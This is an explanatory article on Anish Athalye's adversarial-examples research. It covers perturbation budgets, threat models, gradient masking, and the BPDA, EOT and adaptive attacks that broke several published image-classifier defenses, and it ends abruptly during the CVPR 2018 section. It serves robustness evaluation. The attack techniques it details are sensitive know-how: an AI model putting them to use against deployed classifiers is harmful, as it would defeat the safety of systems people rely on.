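# Anish Athalye on adaptive attacks and false claims of robustness

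## Athalye's work and what a defense claims

Anish Athalye is a computer scientist whose best-known work in machine learning concerns adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have known since at least 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and many have proposed defenses, which are models or components added to models that are meant to stay accurate on such inputs. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the number of defense papers at over 200. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine of the newest defenses and found that most did not work as well as claimed.

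Athalye and his co-authors concluded from this that anyone testing a defense should attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and that a defense gives its makers false confidence if it only hides the information attackers usually follow. To judge either conclusion, readers need to know what the makers of a defense claim for it, and that claim has several parts that are easy to leave out.

### Career, and who said what

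Athalye earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2017 and his doctorate there in September 2024. His thesis, Athalye (2024), *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, is about computer security, not machine learning. A speaker biography on InfoconDB, a directory of security conferences, lists his work on neural networks as something he does in his free time.

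MIT News recounted in 2019 how Athalye and three fellow students, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Jessy Lin, set out to refute a study's claim that a self-driving car would be safe from doctored objects because it sees them from many angles. They printed three-dimensional turtles that an image classifier classified as rifles. In 2018, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published three papers he co-authored: one on objects of this kind, one on attackers who can only send queries to a model, and the paper on defenses with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, Carlini's doctoral advisor at Berkeley. The paper on defenses won one of the conference's two Best Paper Awards (ICML, 2018). Athalye also co-founded robust-ml.org, a public list of defenses and the analyses that test them. The project's code page, Robust ML, offers a small software package in which the makers of a defense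 can specify exactly what they claim.

In 2021 Athalye founded Cleanlab with Curtis Northcutt and Jonas Mueller, and he served as its chief technology officer. The company's software finds and fixes errors in datasets used to train AI. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) announced on January 28, 2026 that Handshake, which supplies human-labeled data to AI developers, had bought Cleanlab. According to TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*, the main purpose was to hire nine key employees, including Athalye, into Handshake's research organization. His most recent known position is in that organization.

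Athalye made very little of the case against weak defenses on his own, since the papers are joint work. Alone, he wrote a tutorial on his blog in July 2017 and a 2018 post on the forum Hacker News that announced robust-ml.org and argued for attacking defenses with full knowledge of them. He also made a few remarks to reporters. He told Scientific American, in a passage that MIT News excerpted, that some neural networks outperform humans and yet "we can trick them pretty easily". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the longest guide to testing defenses, lists its nine authors by how much they contributed to the text, and Athalye is second.

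The blunter lines in the two sets of slides from ICML 2018 are Carlini's wording, even where Athalye surely agreed. Both sets carry all three names, but the closing slide of each gives one e-mail address for "Anish" and another, Carlini's, for "Me". Carlini writes that he used the second talk to give advice on evaluation, and he states on his website that he presented the paper at the conference. One talk that does list Athalye as a speaker, Ilyas, Engstrom and Athalye (2018), *Fooling neural networks in the physical world*, covered attacks on real objects, not defenses.

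### A cat, two gray levels and some guacamole

Athalye's 2017 tutorial, *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrates an attack on Inception v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's first five guesses include the right class for 93.9% of test photographs. Athalye gave it a photograph of a cat, which it labeled correctly. He then picked "guacamole" arbitrarily as a target and ran a short program that changed the picture. The result looks identical to the original, but the network labels it guacamole with a probability of about 99%.

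A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of pixels and records the strength of red, green and blue in each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255. Athalye allowed the program to change each number by at most 2, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 118 to 122.

This way of measuring a change, by the largest shift in any single number, is called ℓ∞ distance (read "L-infinity"). Researchers call the limit on this distance the perturbation budget and write it as ε, or epsilon. They usually divide the color values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the budgets look more obscure. The most common budget in the 2018 paper is ε = 0.031, which Athalye and colleagues give as 8/256. On the original scale of 0 to 255, this means that no color value may change by more than about 8.

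The other common measure is the root-mean-square change, which the 2018 paper uses as its version of ℓ2 distance. It is the square root of the average squared change across all color values. The two measures can give very different results. If an attacker changes one color value in a 299-by-299 picture from 0 to 1 and leaves the other 268,202 alone, the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, but the root-mean-square change is about 0.002. A defense might well hold under one measure and fail under the other, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a budget stated without its measure.

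Neither measure captures what people mean by an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's slides for the second ICML talk give two definitions. The first, an input crafted to fool a neural network, is marked as correct but hard to formalize. The second, a misclassified input within distance ε of a given one, is marked as incomplete but easy to formalize. Nearly all the research uses the second. Carlini and colleagues concede that such distance budgets are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. A malware author, for instance, doesn't care whether the new program resembles the old one, only that it still does its damage and evades the detector. They defend the small budget by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker. That seems right, and it also means that passing the test is much weaker evidence about a model's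 robustness than failing it.

### How the search works

Inception v3 takes in the color values and outputs a probability for each class. The loss for a class is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is near 0 when the probability is near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. In training, engineers compute the loss for the correct class on many photographs and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. An attacker changes the photograph instead of the weights.

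The gradient shows which way to adjust the picture. For a picture of this size, the gradient is a list of 268,203 slopes, one per color value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one pass, without testing the color values one by one.

With that in hand, the attack in Athalye's tutorial, projected gradient descent, is short. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one and t for the target class:

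1. Start with x′ = x.
2. Take a small step that makes the target likelier: x′ ← x′ + α · ∇ log P(t | x′). Here P(t | x′) is the probability the network gives to the target, ∇ stands for the gradient, and α sets the size of the step.
3. Push every color value that has strayed too far back to the nearest allowed one, so that it lies between x − ε and x + ε and is still a valid color. This is the "projection".
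4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the loss stops falling.

For the cat, the loss for "guacamole" was 4.19 on the tenth round, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5%. The probability rose to about 56% by round 20 and about 97% by round 30. Athalye stopped at round 100.

These methods are called gradient-based attacks. An attacker who doesn't need a particular wrong answer can use the same loop to raise the loss for the correct class until the model picks another class. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 rounds, as needed, and they say that the exact choice of method matters far less than taking many steps. For root-mean-square budgets, they used an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which penalizes large changes instead of cutting them off.

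The guacamole cat no longer fooled the network when it was rotated by 22.5 degrees, because the attack had optimized the wrong objective. Athalye fixed this with a few lines of code that averaged the loss at each step over ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. He also raised the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255. After 300 rounds, he had a picture that the network called guacamole even when he rotated it.

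Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, researchers would measure it against the best possible attack within the budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that this worst case is well defined but usually intractable to compute, so researchers run the attacks they have and report the result. Because a better attack can only lower the number, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

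Random testing doesn't solve this. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searching for one may find it quickly.

### The threat model

Anyone who proposes a defense has to state its threat model, which describes the attackers it is supposed to stop. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

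An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack, as with the guacamole). Targeted attacks are harder, so a defender who claims to stop only those makes a weaker claim. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless used targeted attacks on ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind Inception v3, because it has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack could succeed by making a model label a German shepherd a Doberman, which is hardly a security failure.

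An attacker's capabilities depend mostly on the budget and how it is measured. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial caps on computing effort, such as limiting an attack to fewer than several thousand rounds. They write that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

An attacker's knowledge is usually labeled white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defense. If the defense makes random choices as it runs, a white-box attacker in the 2018 paper knows their probabilities but not their outcomes. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The query paper that Athalye wrote with Ilyas, Engstrom and Lin, listed among labsix's *Papers*, separates three black-box cases: an attacker with a limited number of queries, one who sees only part of the output, and one who sees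 only the final label. Athalye and colleagues found that authors used such labels so loosely that it was better to list what the attacker has. Their list includes the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness, and the kind of query access. They think any compelling threat model must give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

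The threat model also limits which attacks count against a defense. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Someone who beats it with small ℓ∞ changes has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defense, because the claim did not cover ℓ∞ changes. They argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, and is not much use to science in either case.

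### What a complete claim looks like

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a well-stated claim, in which a defense achieves an illustrative 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion with ε = 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. Such a claim is useful because a skeptic knows exactly how to test it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images, the claim is false if the skeptic can make the model fail on more than 1,000 of those images without changing any color value by more than about 8 steps out of 255.

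The claim "our model is robust to adversarial examples" includes no accuracy figure, perturbation budget, distance measure or description of what the attacker knows. If a critic breaks the model, its makers can always reply that they had a weaker attacker in mind. "Our model is 90% accurate against projected gradient descent" sounds more scientific but is hardly better, because it covers only one attack method and an attacker may try another.

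Even the model sentence doesn't name the dataset. The slides for the second ICML talk do name one, in an example claim of 90% accuracy on ImageNet against a white-box attacker whose ℓ2 distortion is less than 5. But the example doesn't specify how the distortion is measured. If it is a root-mean-square change on the scale from 0 to 1, the limit is meaningless, because no change can exceed 1. If it is the plain length of the change, without averaging, then on a 299-by-299 picture it works out to about 2.5 steps out of 255 per color value. Presumably the second reading is right, but a slide about how to state a claim well should have specified the measure.

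The claim also needs to include the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. Carlini and colleagues ask for this because a defense that ruins ordinary performance may not be worth having.

Athalye and colleagues also want other people to be able to test a defense, so they ask its makers to specify it completely, down to every setting, and preferably to release the code and the trained model. At the time, the makers of four of the nine defenses had released complete code. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing their security.

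## Gradient masking and why it gives false confidence

The attack in Athalye's tutorial follows the gradient to search for an adversarial example, so it works only if the gradient leads to one. On some models it doesn't, and the attack fails whether or not an adversarial example exists. A researcher who then reports robust accuracy has mostly measured how weak the attack was.

### A classifier that rounds its input

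Suppose an engineer adds a step before an ordinary image classifier to round each color value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146 and so on up to 255. A value of 120 becomes 109, and so do 119 and 121. For almost every color value, a slight change to the input leaves the output the same, so the slope of the loss is zero. Each step of the attack therefore adds zero to the picture, and after 100 steps the attacker still has the original photograph.

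But the adversarial examples still exist. If the attacker can change each color value by up to 8, they can raise 120 to 128, which the first step rounds to 146. The rest of the network then receives a change of about 36 instead of 8. About 44% of the possible color values are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work. An attacker who knows about the rounding can therefore cause many misclassifications, while one who only follows the gradient will wrongly conclude that the model is perfectly robust.

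Gradient masking occurs when a model lacks gradients that are useful to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. The term is older than Athalye's work on defenses. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) applies it to defenses that spoil the gradient, whether intentionally or not. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defenses whose design necessarily causes masking, as rounding does. They contrast these with networks whose gradients become misleading through training, for example by pointing the wrong way.

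In the slides for the first ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues ask whether obfuscated gradients are just gradient masking. They answer no, arguing that otherwise seven of the nine defenses they studied wouldn't have relied on obfuscated gradients. The argument is weak because their own paper defines obfuscated gradients as a kind of gradient masking. Still, the count suggests that researchers could know about masking and build it into a defense without noticing.

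The nine defenses come from the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They report completely breaking six of the seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly breaking the seventh. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, withstood their attacks.

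### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues get around it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass runs the input through every layer to get the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the input, multiplying the slopes of the layers, so a single layer with zero slope makes the whole gradient zero. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the operation that blocks the gradient with a smooth one that behaves similarly.

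The simplest case is a defense that cleans up a picture before classifying it. Write g for the cleaning step and f for the classifier, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). Cleaning should leave a picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that g has a slope of 1:

∇f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the ordinary gradient there, and applies it to the uncleaned picture. With the rounding classifier, this gives the attacker a direction in which to push the value of 120, even though the true slope is zero. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more rounds. The attacker also has to limit the swap to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version on the forward pass too, the attack was useless against one defense and many times weaker against another.

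Thermometer encoding illustrates the technique. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed replacing each color value with a row of zeros and ones. For a color value x between 0 and 1 and l levels, entry k is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted the network to behave less linearly, but each entry jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so they designed a special attack to test the encoding. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, their model kept 50% accuracy against this attack. It kept 80% when they added adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

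For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which rises steadily once x passes k/l. Rounding it up gives back the thermometer code. (Their paper has it rounded down, which would make nearly every entry 0 and is presumably a slip.) Accuracy without adversarial training fell from 50% to 0%, and even at half the budget only 1% was left. With adversarial training it fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without any thermometer encoding reaches about 50%, so the encoding had made things worse. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model had trained against a weak attack and couldn't cope with a stronger one.

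Other researchers removed the gradient on purpose. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, argued that a strong defense of this type should be non-differentiable and random. They even counted it against adversarial training that the resulting network is differentiable. One of their two best defenses drops random pixels and fills the gaps with the simplest picture that fits the rest. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over the random choices and brought accuracy on ImageNet down to 0%. They did this with a root-mean-square change of 0.005, the smallest budget that Guo's team had considered. (The text of their paper has 0.05 in one place, which can't be right for a change of 1% relative to the picture.)

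According to a footnote in the 2018 paper, Guo's team replied that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process. That may well be true, and it matches their tests, in which attackers knew the network but not the defense. But the reply gives up part of their original goal, which was to build defenses that work when the attacker has information about them. They had faulted earlier work for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works.

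### Stochastic gradients and the turtle

If a defense makes random choices each time it runs, the gradient also changes from run to run. A step that helps the attacker under one set of choices may be useless under the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye's tutorial used to keep the guacamole cat working under rotation. For a random transformation t,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

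where E stands for the average over all possible transformations. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing k fresh transformations at every step and averaging the results.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) devised EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for physical objects, whose appearance varies randomly with the angle, the light and the camera. They let x be the color pattern on an object's surface and t(x) the image of the object from some viewpoint. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b, which is easy to differentiate. For the printed objects, they also varied the lighting, the camera noise and the printer's color errors.

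Athalye and his colleagues took 100 photographs of the 3D-printed turtle. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and labeled it a turtle in only 2. It had correctly labeled an unaltered printed turtle every time. The attack worked less well on a baseball meant to be classified as espresso, which was labeled espresso in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10. These percentages depend on the choice of viewpoints, because the researchers took the photographs by walking around the objects and moving the camera up and down.

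EOT fails when the randomness is too strong. For instance, no adversarial image can reliably fool a classifier if a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. This doesn't help a defender much, since no classifier could recognize ordinary images after that either.

The same averaging defeated a defense by Cihang Xie and colleagues. The defense resizes each ImageNet photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331 at a random position. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. In their strongest test, Xie's team optimized each adversarial example against a small, fixed set of combinations, and Inception v3 kept 32.8% accuracy on the images it had originally classified correctly. The team dismissed an attack over a larger set as computationally impossible.

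Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations throughout the attack, so they didn't need to try every one, and the picture couldn't be fitted to a fixed few. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% at ε = 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

Their other result on a random defense needed correcting. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, introduced a method that randomly switches off neurons in a trained network, keeps the most active ones more often, and scales up the rest. The 2018 attack averaged ten gradients per step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. But Dhillon and Carlini explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that Carlini had rebuilt the defense incorrectly, leaving out the step that averages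 its output over many runs. Against the correct version, the attack mostly failed even after 10,000 rounds, and accuracy stayed at the level Dhillon's team had claimed.

Dhillon and Carlini then tried BPDA, keeping the random pruning on the forward pass and ignoring it on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion about this defense was right, but for two years the published evidence for it was wrong. They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse.

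### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses run a long computation before classifying an input, which effectively makes the network extremely deep. The backward pass then multiplies many slopes together. The product vanishes if the slopes are mostly below 1 (0.9 multiplied by itself 200 times is less than a billionth) and explodes if they are mostly above 1.

The proposed answer is a change of variable, or reparameterization. Let g be the long computation. The attacker looks for a function h that is easy to differentiate and produces only pictures that g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker sets x = h(z) and searches over z. Since f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the gradient never has to pass through g.

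Defense-GAN, a defense for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, invites this attack. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify x, it searches for the z whose picture G(z) comes closest to x and classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues searched over z themselves, minimizing

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gets the picture wrong and c sets how much that counts. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures every time, with an average change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended model. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these pictures alone and misclassify them.

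The actual Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, so it shifted the pictures slightly, and the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, which replaces a picture with a more probable one nearby, and cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. The change of variable therefore broke none of the seven defenses as built. It did show that the idea behind Defense-GAN is unsound, and that some of the defense's robustness came from its imperfect search.

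### What was left of the seven

| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | BPDA | 0% (30% with adversarial training) |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | EOT; BPDA in the erratum | 0% (0.1% in the erratum) |
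| Input randomization | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | BPDA | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the teams that built the defenses, and they thank members of five of the seven teams for discussions. Their paper records objections from only two teams, Guo's and Xingjun Ma's, the latter of which built the LID detector.

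In the talk slides, Athalye and colleagues concede another complaint, that they broke the parts of some defenses only separately. They reply that a combination of weak defenses is usually still weak unless someone can argue that the parts cover each other's weaknesses. Two of their own tests support this: adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse, and adding PixelDefend didn't improve it. But they report no attack on Guo's combined transformations, which did better than the single ones in Guo's tests, so readers have only the general rule for judging that combination.

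### A detector that only half fits

The LID detector, the remaining entry in the table, is an odd case. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how an input's nearest neighbors are spaced inside the network. With r₁ to rₖ as the distances to the k nearest normal examples, they estimate

LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹.

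If all the neighbors lie at about the same distance, the logarithms are close to zero and the LID is large. The LID tended to be larger for adversarial examples than for normal ones, so they trained a detector on the difference.

Ma's team told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't meant their detector as a defense. A version of their paper from March 2018, after the attack had appeared, also states that the main goal is to characterize adversarial examples. That is a reasonable objection to a table that lists the detector among broken defenses. Still, Ma and colleagues did make a claim of robustness. They reported that a white-box attack designed to fool the classifier and lower the LID at once failed every time against the full detector, on all three datasets, and they concluded that targeting the LID doesn't make detection harder.

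That attack failed because of obfuscated gradients. The gradient gives the direction toward or away from the current nearest neighbors, but as the attack changes the image, other examples become the nearest ones. Athalye and colleagues found that, as a result, gradient descent can't reliably lower the LID.

They broke the detector without solving this problem. They ignored it and attacked the plain classifier, whose gradients work fine, and they kept pushing until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong answer. At ε = 0.015 this left 2% accuracy, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. (The 5% in their summary table is for a budget twice as large, and they don't explain why more accuracy survived there.)

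An attacker who had never heard of the detector could have done this. Better gradients in Ma's test would have exposed the weakness sooner, but they weren't the only problem. The detector would have failed even with perfect gradients, because not all adversarial examples have a high LID. Ma and colleagues had trained and tested it on attacks with default settings and left attack confidence to future work. The count of seven therefore slightly overstates how much gradient masking explains. Six defenses looked robust mainly because their gradients were useless, while the detector looked robust partly for that reason and partly because Ma and colleagues had tested it on too narrow a range of attacks.

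### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, and more. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign in its makers' own tests: accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model.
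3. **Attacks without a budget fall short of 100% success.** An attacker who may change a picture without limit can turn it into a picture of something else. Yet the unlimited attack that Defense-GAN's makers tried fooled even their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't.** Trying 100,000 random points within the budget is a very crude search, and following a useful gradient should beat it.
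5. **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one.

They add that these signs may not cover every case of masking. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use it this way and gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, and its developers had reported none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version of it raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend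 adding an EOT attack to the list but concede that even this may miss some cases.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes a different criticism, that most of the signs can show only whether there is masking, not how much. In the noise example, most of the network's robustness was real and only the improvement was false, which a yes-or-no answer would not reveal.

Showing one of the signs is much stronger evidence than showing none, but it only helps if somebody checks for them. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defense paper that one of the top security conferences accepted even though the paper's own figures showed that the evaluation had gone wrong. The evaluation code had a bug, and after Carlini changed one line of the code, the model's accuracy dropped to 0%.

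## Why a defense must face attackers who know it

The warning signs can expose a bad test, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a good one must include an adaptive attack. The attacker builds this attack after the defense is fully specified, knows how the defense works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defense, the attacker gets to adapt again. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to the test data in machine learning, which engineers are supposed to leave alone until the model is finished.

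### What counts as adaptive

A strong attack isn't necessarily adaptive. Projected gradient descent with 10,000 steps is a strong standard attack, but it fails against the rounding classifier, while a much shorter attack that accounts for the rounding would succeed.

Testing a defense against a held-out attack, meaning one that the defenders didn't train on, isn't enough either. Carlini and colleagues recommend such attacks because a model may learn to resist only the attack it trained against. But the held-out attack was designed with other models in mind, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

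The weakest opponent is the oblivious attacker, who doesn't know there is a defense and attacks the classifier as if it were undefended. Some researchers have called even these attackers "white-box" when they can see the classifier's weights.

### The argument and its premises

Athalye called security a negative goal in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues said the same of adversarial robustness a year later. A defender has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because a single one that works is enough to break the defense. This follows from what it means to claim robustness. It also implies that no number of failed attacks can prove the claim, however well the attackers knew the defense. A failed adaptive attack is only evidence of robustness, and how strong that evidence is depends on how good the attacker was.

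The argument also assumes that defenders can't keep the design secret, which is Kerckhoffs's principle again. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets, as cryptographers allow secret keys, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A defense may also make new random choices for each input if the attacker knows their distribution. But it can't rely on keeping secret a single random vector that it always adds to the output, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

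Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) argued in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable. Athalye and Carlini (2018) reply in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that even a black-box attacker may know which defense is in place and lack only its exact settings. They add that any serious attacker would at least consider that a defense might be present.

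That reply is convincing for published defenses, and Liao's team had put its code online. It is less convincing for a company that keeps its defense secret, because secrecy slows attackers down. But a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. A researcher who wants to know how a model performs in the worst case, rather than against likely attackers, has no reason to count secrecy as protection.

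Carlini and colleagues point out that standard attacks were developed and tuned on existing defenses, so they may well work badly on a new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector built by Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the model's class scores shift suspiciously. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures on which the model is either abnormally confident or almost undecided, and both kinds stand out. Roth's team claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

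Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This cut detection to 17% against the version of the detector with one source of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0% and the classifier was wrong every time. Roth's team had tried averaging too, but with an attack that still made the model overconfident.

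The failure of one attack is therefore little evidence that the next will fail. Tramèr and colleagues go further, claiming that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. They informally call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The claim is plausible because a defender can always look for some quirk of the attack and block that.

Standard attacks are still useful. Carlini and colleagues complain that existing attacks, unmodified, have broken a large number of defenses. A standard attack that succeeds refutes a claim of robustness as thoroughly as any other attack, but it is a mistake to be reassured when it fails.

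### The worst attack for each image

An evaluator who tries several attacks has to combine the results somehow. The obvious way is to report the accuracy under the most successful attack, but this can hide a lot. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a different half of four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | 50% |
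| Attack B | correct | correct | fooled | fooled | 50% |
| Worst attack for each image | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled | 0% |

Neither attack alone gets accuracy below 50%, yet an attacker who has both can fool the model on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. The number to report is

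mean over x of [min over a of f(a(x))],

and not the minimum over attacks of the mean over images. Carlini and colleagues concede that the two are often very close in practice. They prefer the per-image figure anyway, partly because it prevents muddled comparisons in which one defense looks better under one attack and its rival looks better under another.

The rule needs some care when a defense is random. Tramèr and colleagues found that one such classifier got unaltered test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time by chance. If the classifier has an independent 5% chance of error on each try, an attacker who submits the same picture fifty times has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one error. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on how many tries the threat model allows. The ten-out-of-ten rule from the attack on input randomization avoids the problem.

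### Three more defenses from 2018

Soon after the ICLR study, Athalye helped test three more defenses for ImageNet classifiers. Two had been accepted at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference.

| Defense | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Deflection | 81.5% to 98.0% (ℓ2, 0.02 to 0.05) | 0% (ℓ∞, 4/255) |
| Guided denoiser | 75.2% (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 0% (ℓ∞, 4/255) |
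| Adversarial Logit Pairing | 27.9% (ℓ∞, 16/255, targeted) | 0.6% (ℓ∞, 16/255, targeted) |

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, replaced random pixels with nearby ones, mostly away from the main object, and then smoothed the picture. The claimed range covers six attacks, counts only pictures that the model had originally classified correctly, and uses a majority vote over ten runs. All six attacks were oblivious to the defense. Prakash's team left out projected gradient descent, saying it doesn't scale well to large images.

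Athalye and Carlini used that method, with BPDA to get past the pixel replacement, and accuracy fell to 0%. They could also make the model give a wrong answer they had chosen 97% of the time, counting a picture only if the attack worked in nine runs out of ten. The two teams measured distance differently, but a change of at most 4/255 per color value has a root-mean-square of at most 0.016. If the figures from Prakash's team are on the same scale, the attack stayed within even that team's smallest budget.

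The guided denoiser is a neural network that Liao's team trained to clean pictures so that the classifier's internal response matches its response to the original. They called their tests white-box, but a footnote admits that "oblivious" would be the right word. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary projected gradient descent through the denoiser and the classifier together, and it succeeded on every picture. (They describe 4/255 as a stricter limit than the original papers considered, which is wrong here, since Liao's team had tested it.)

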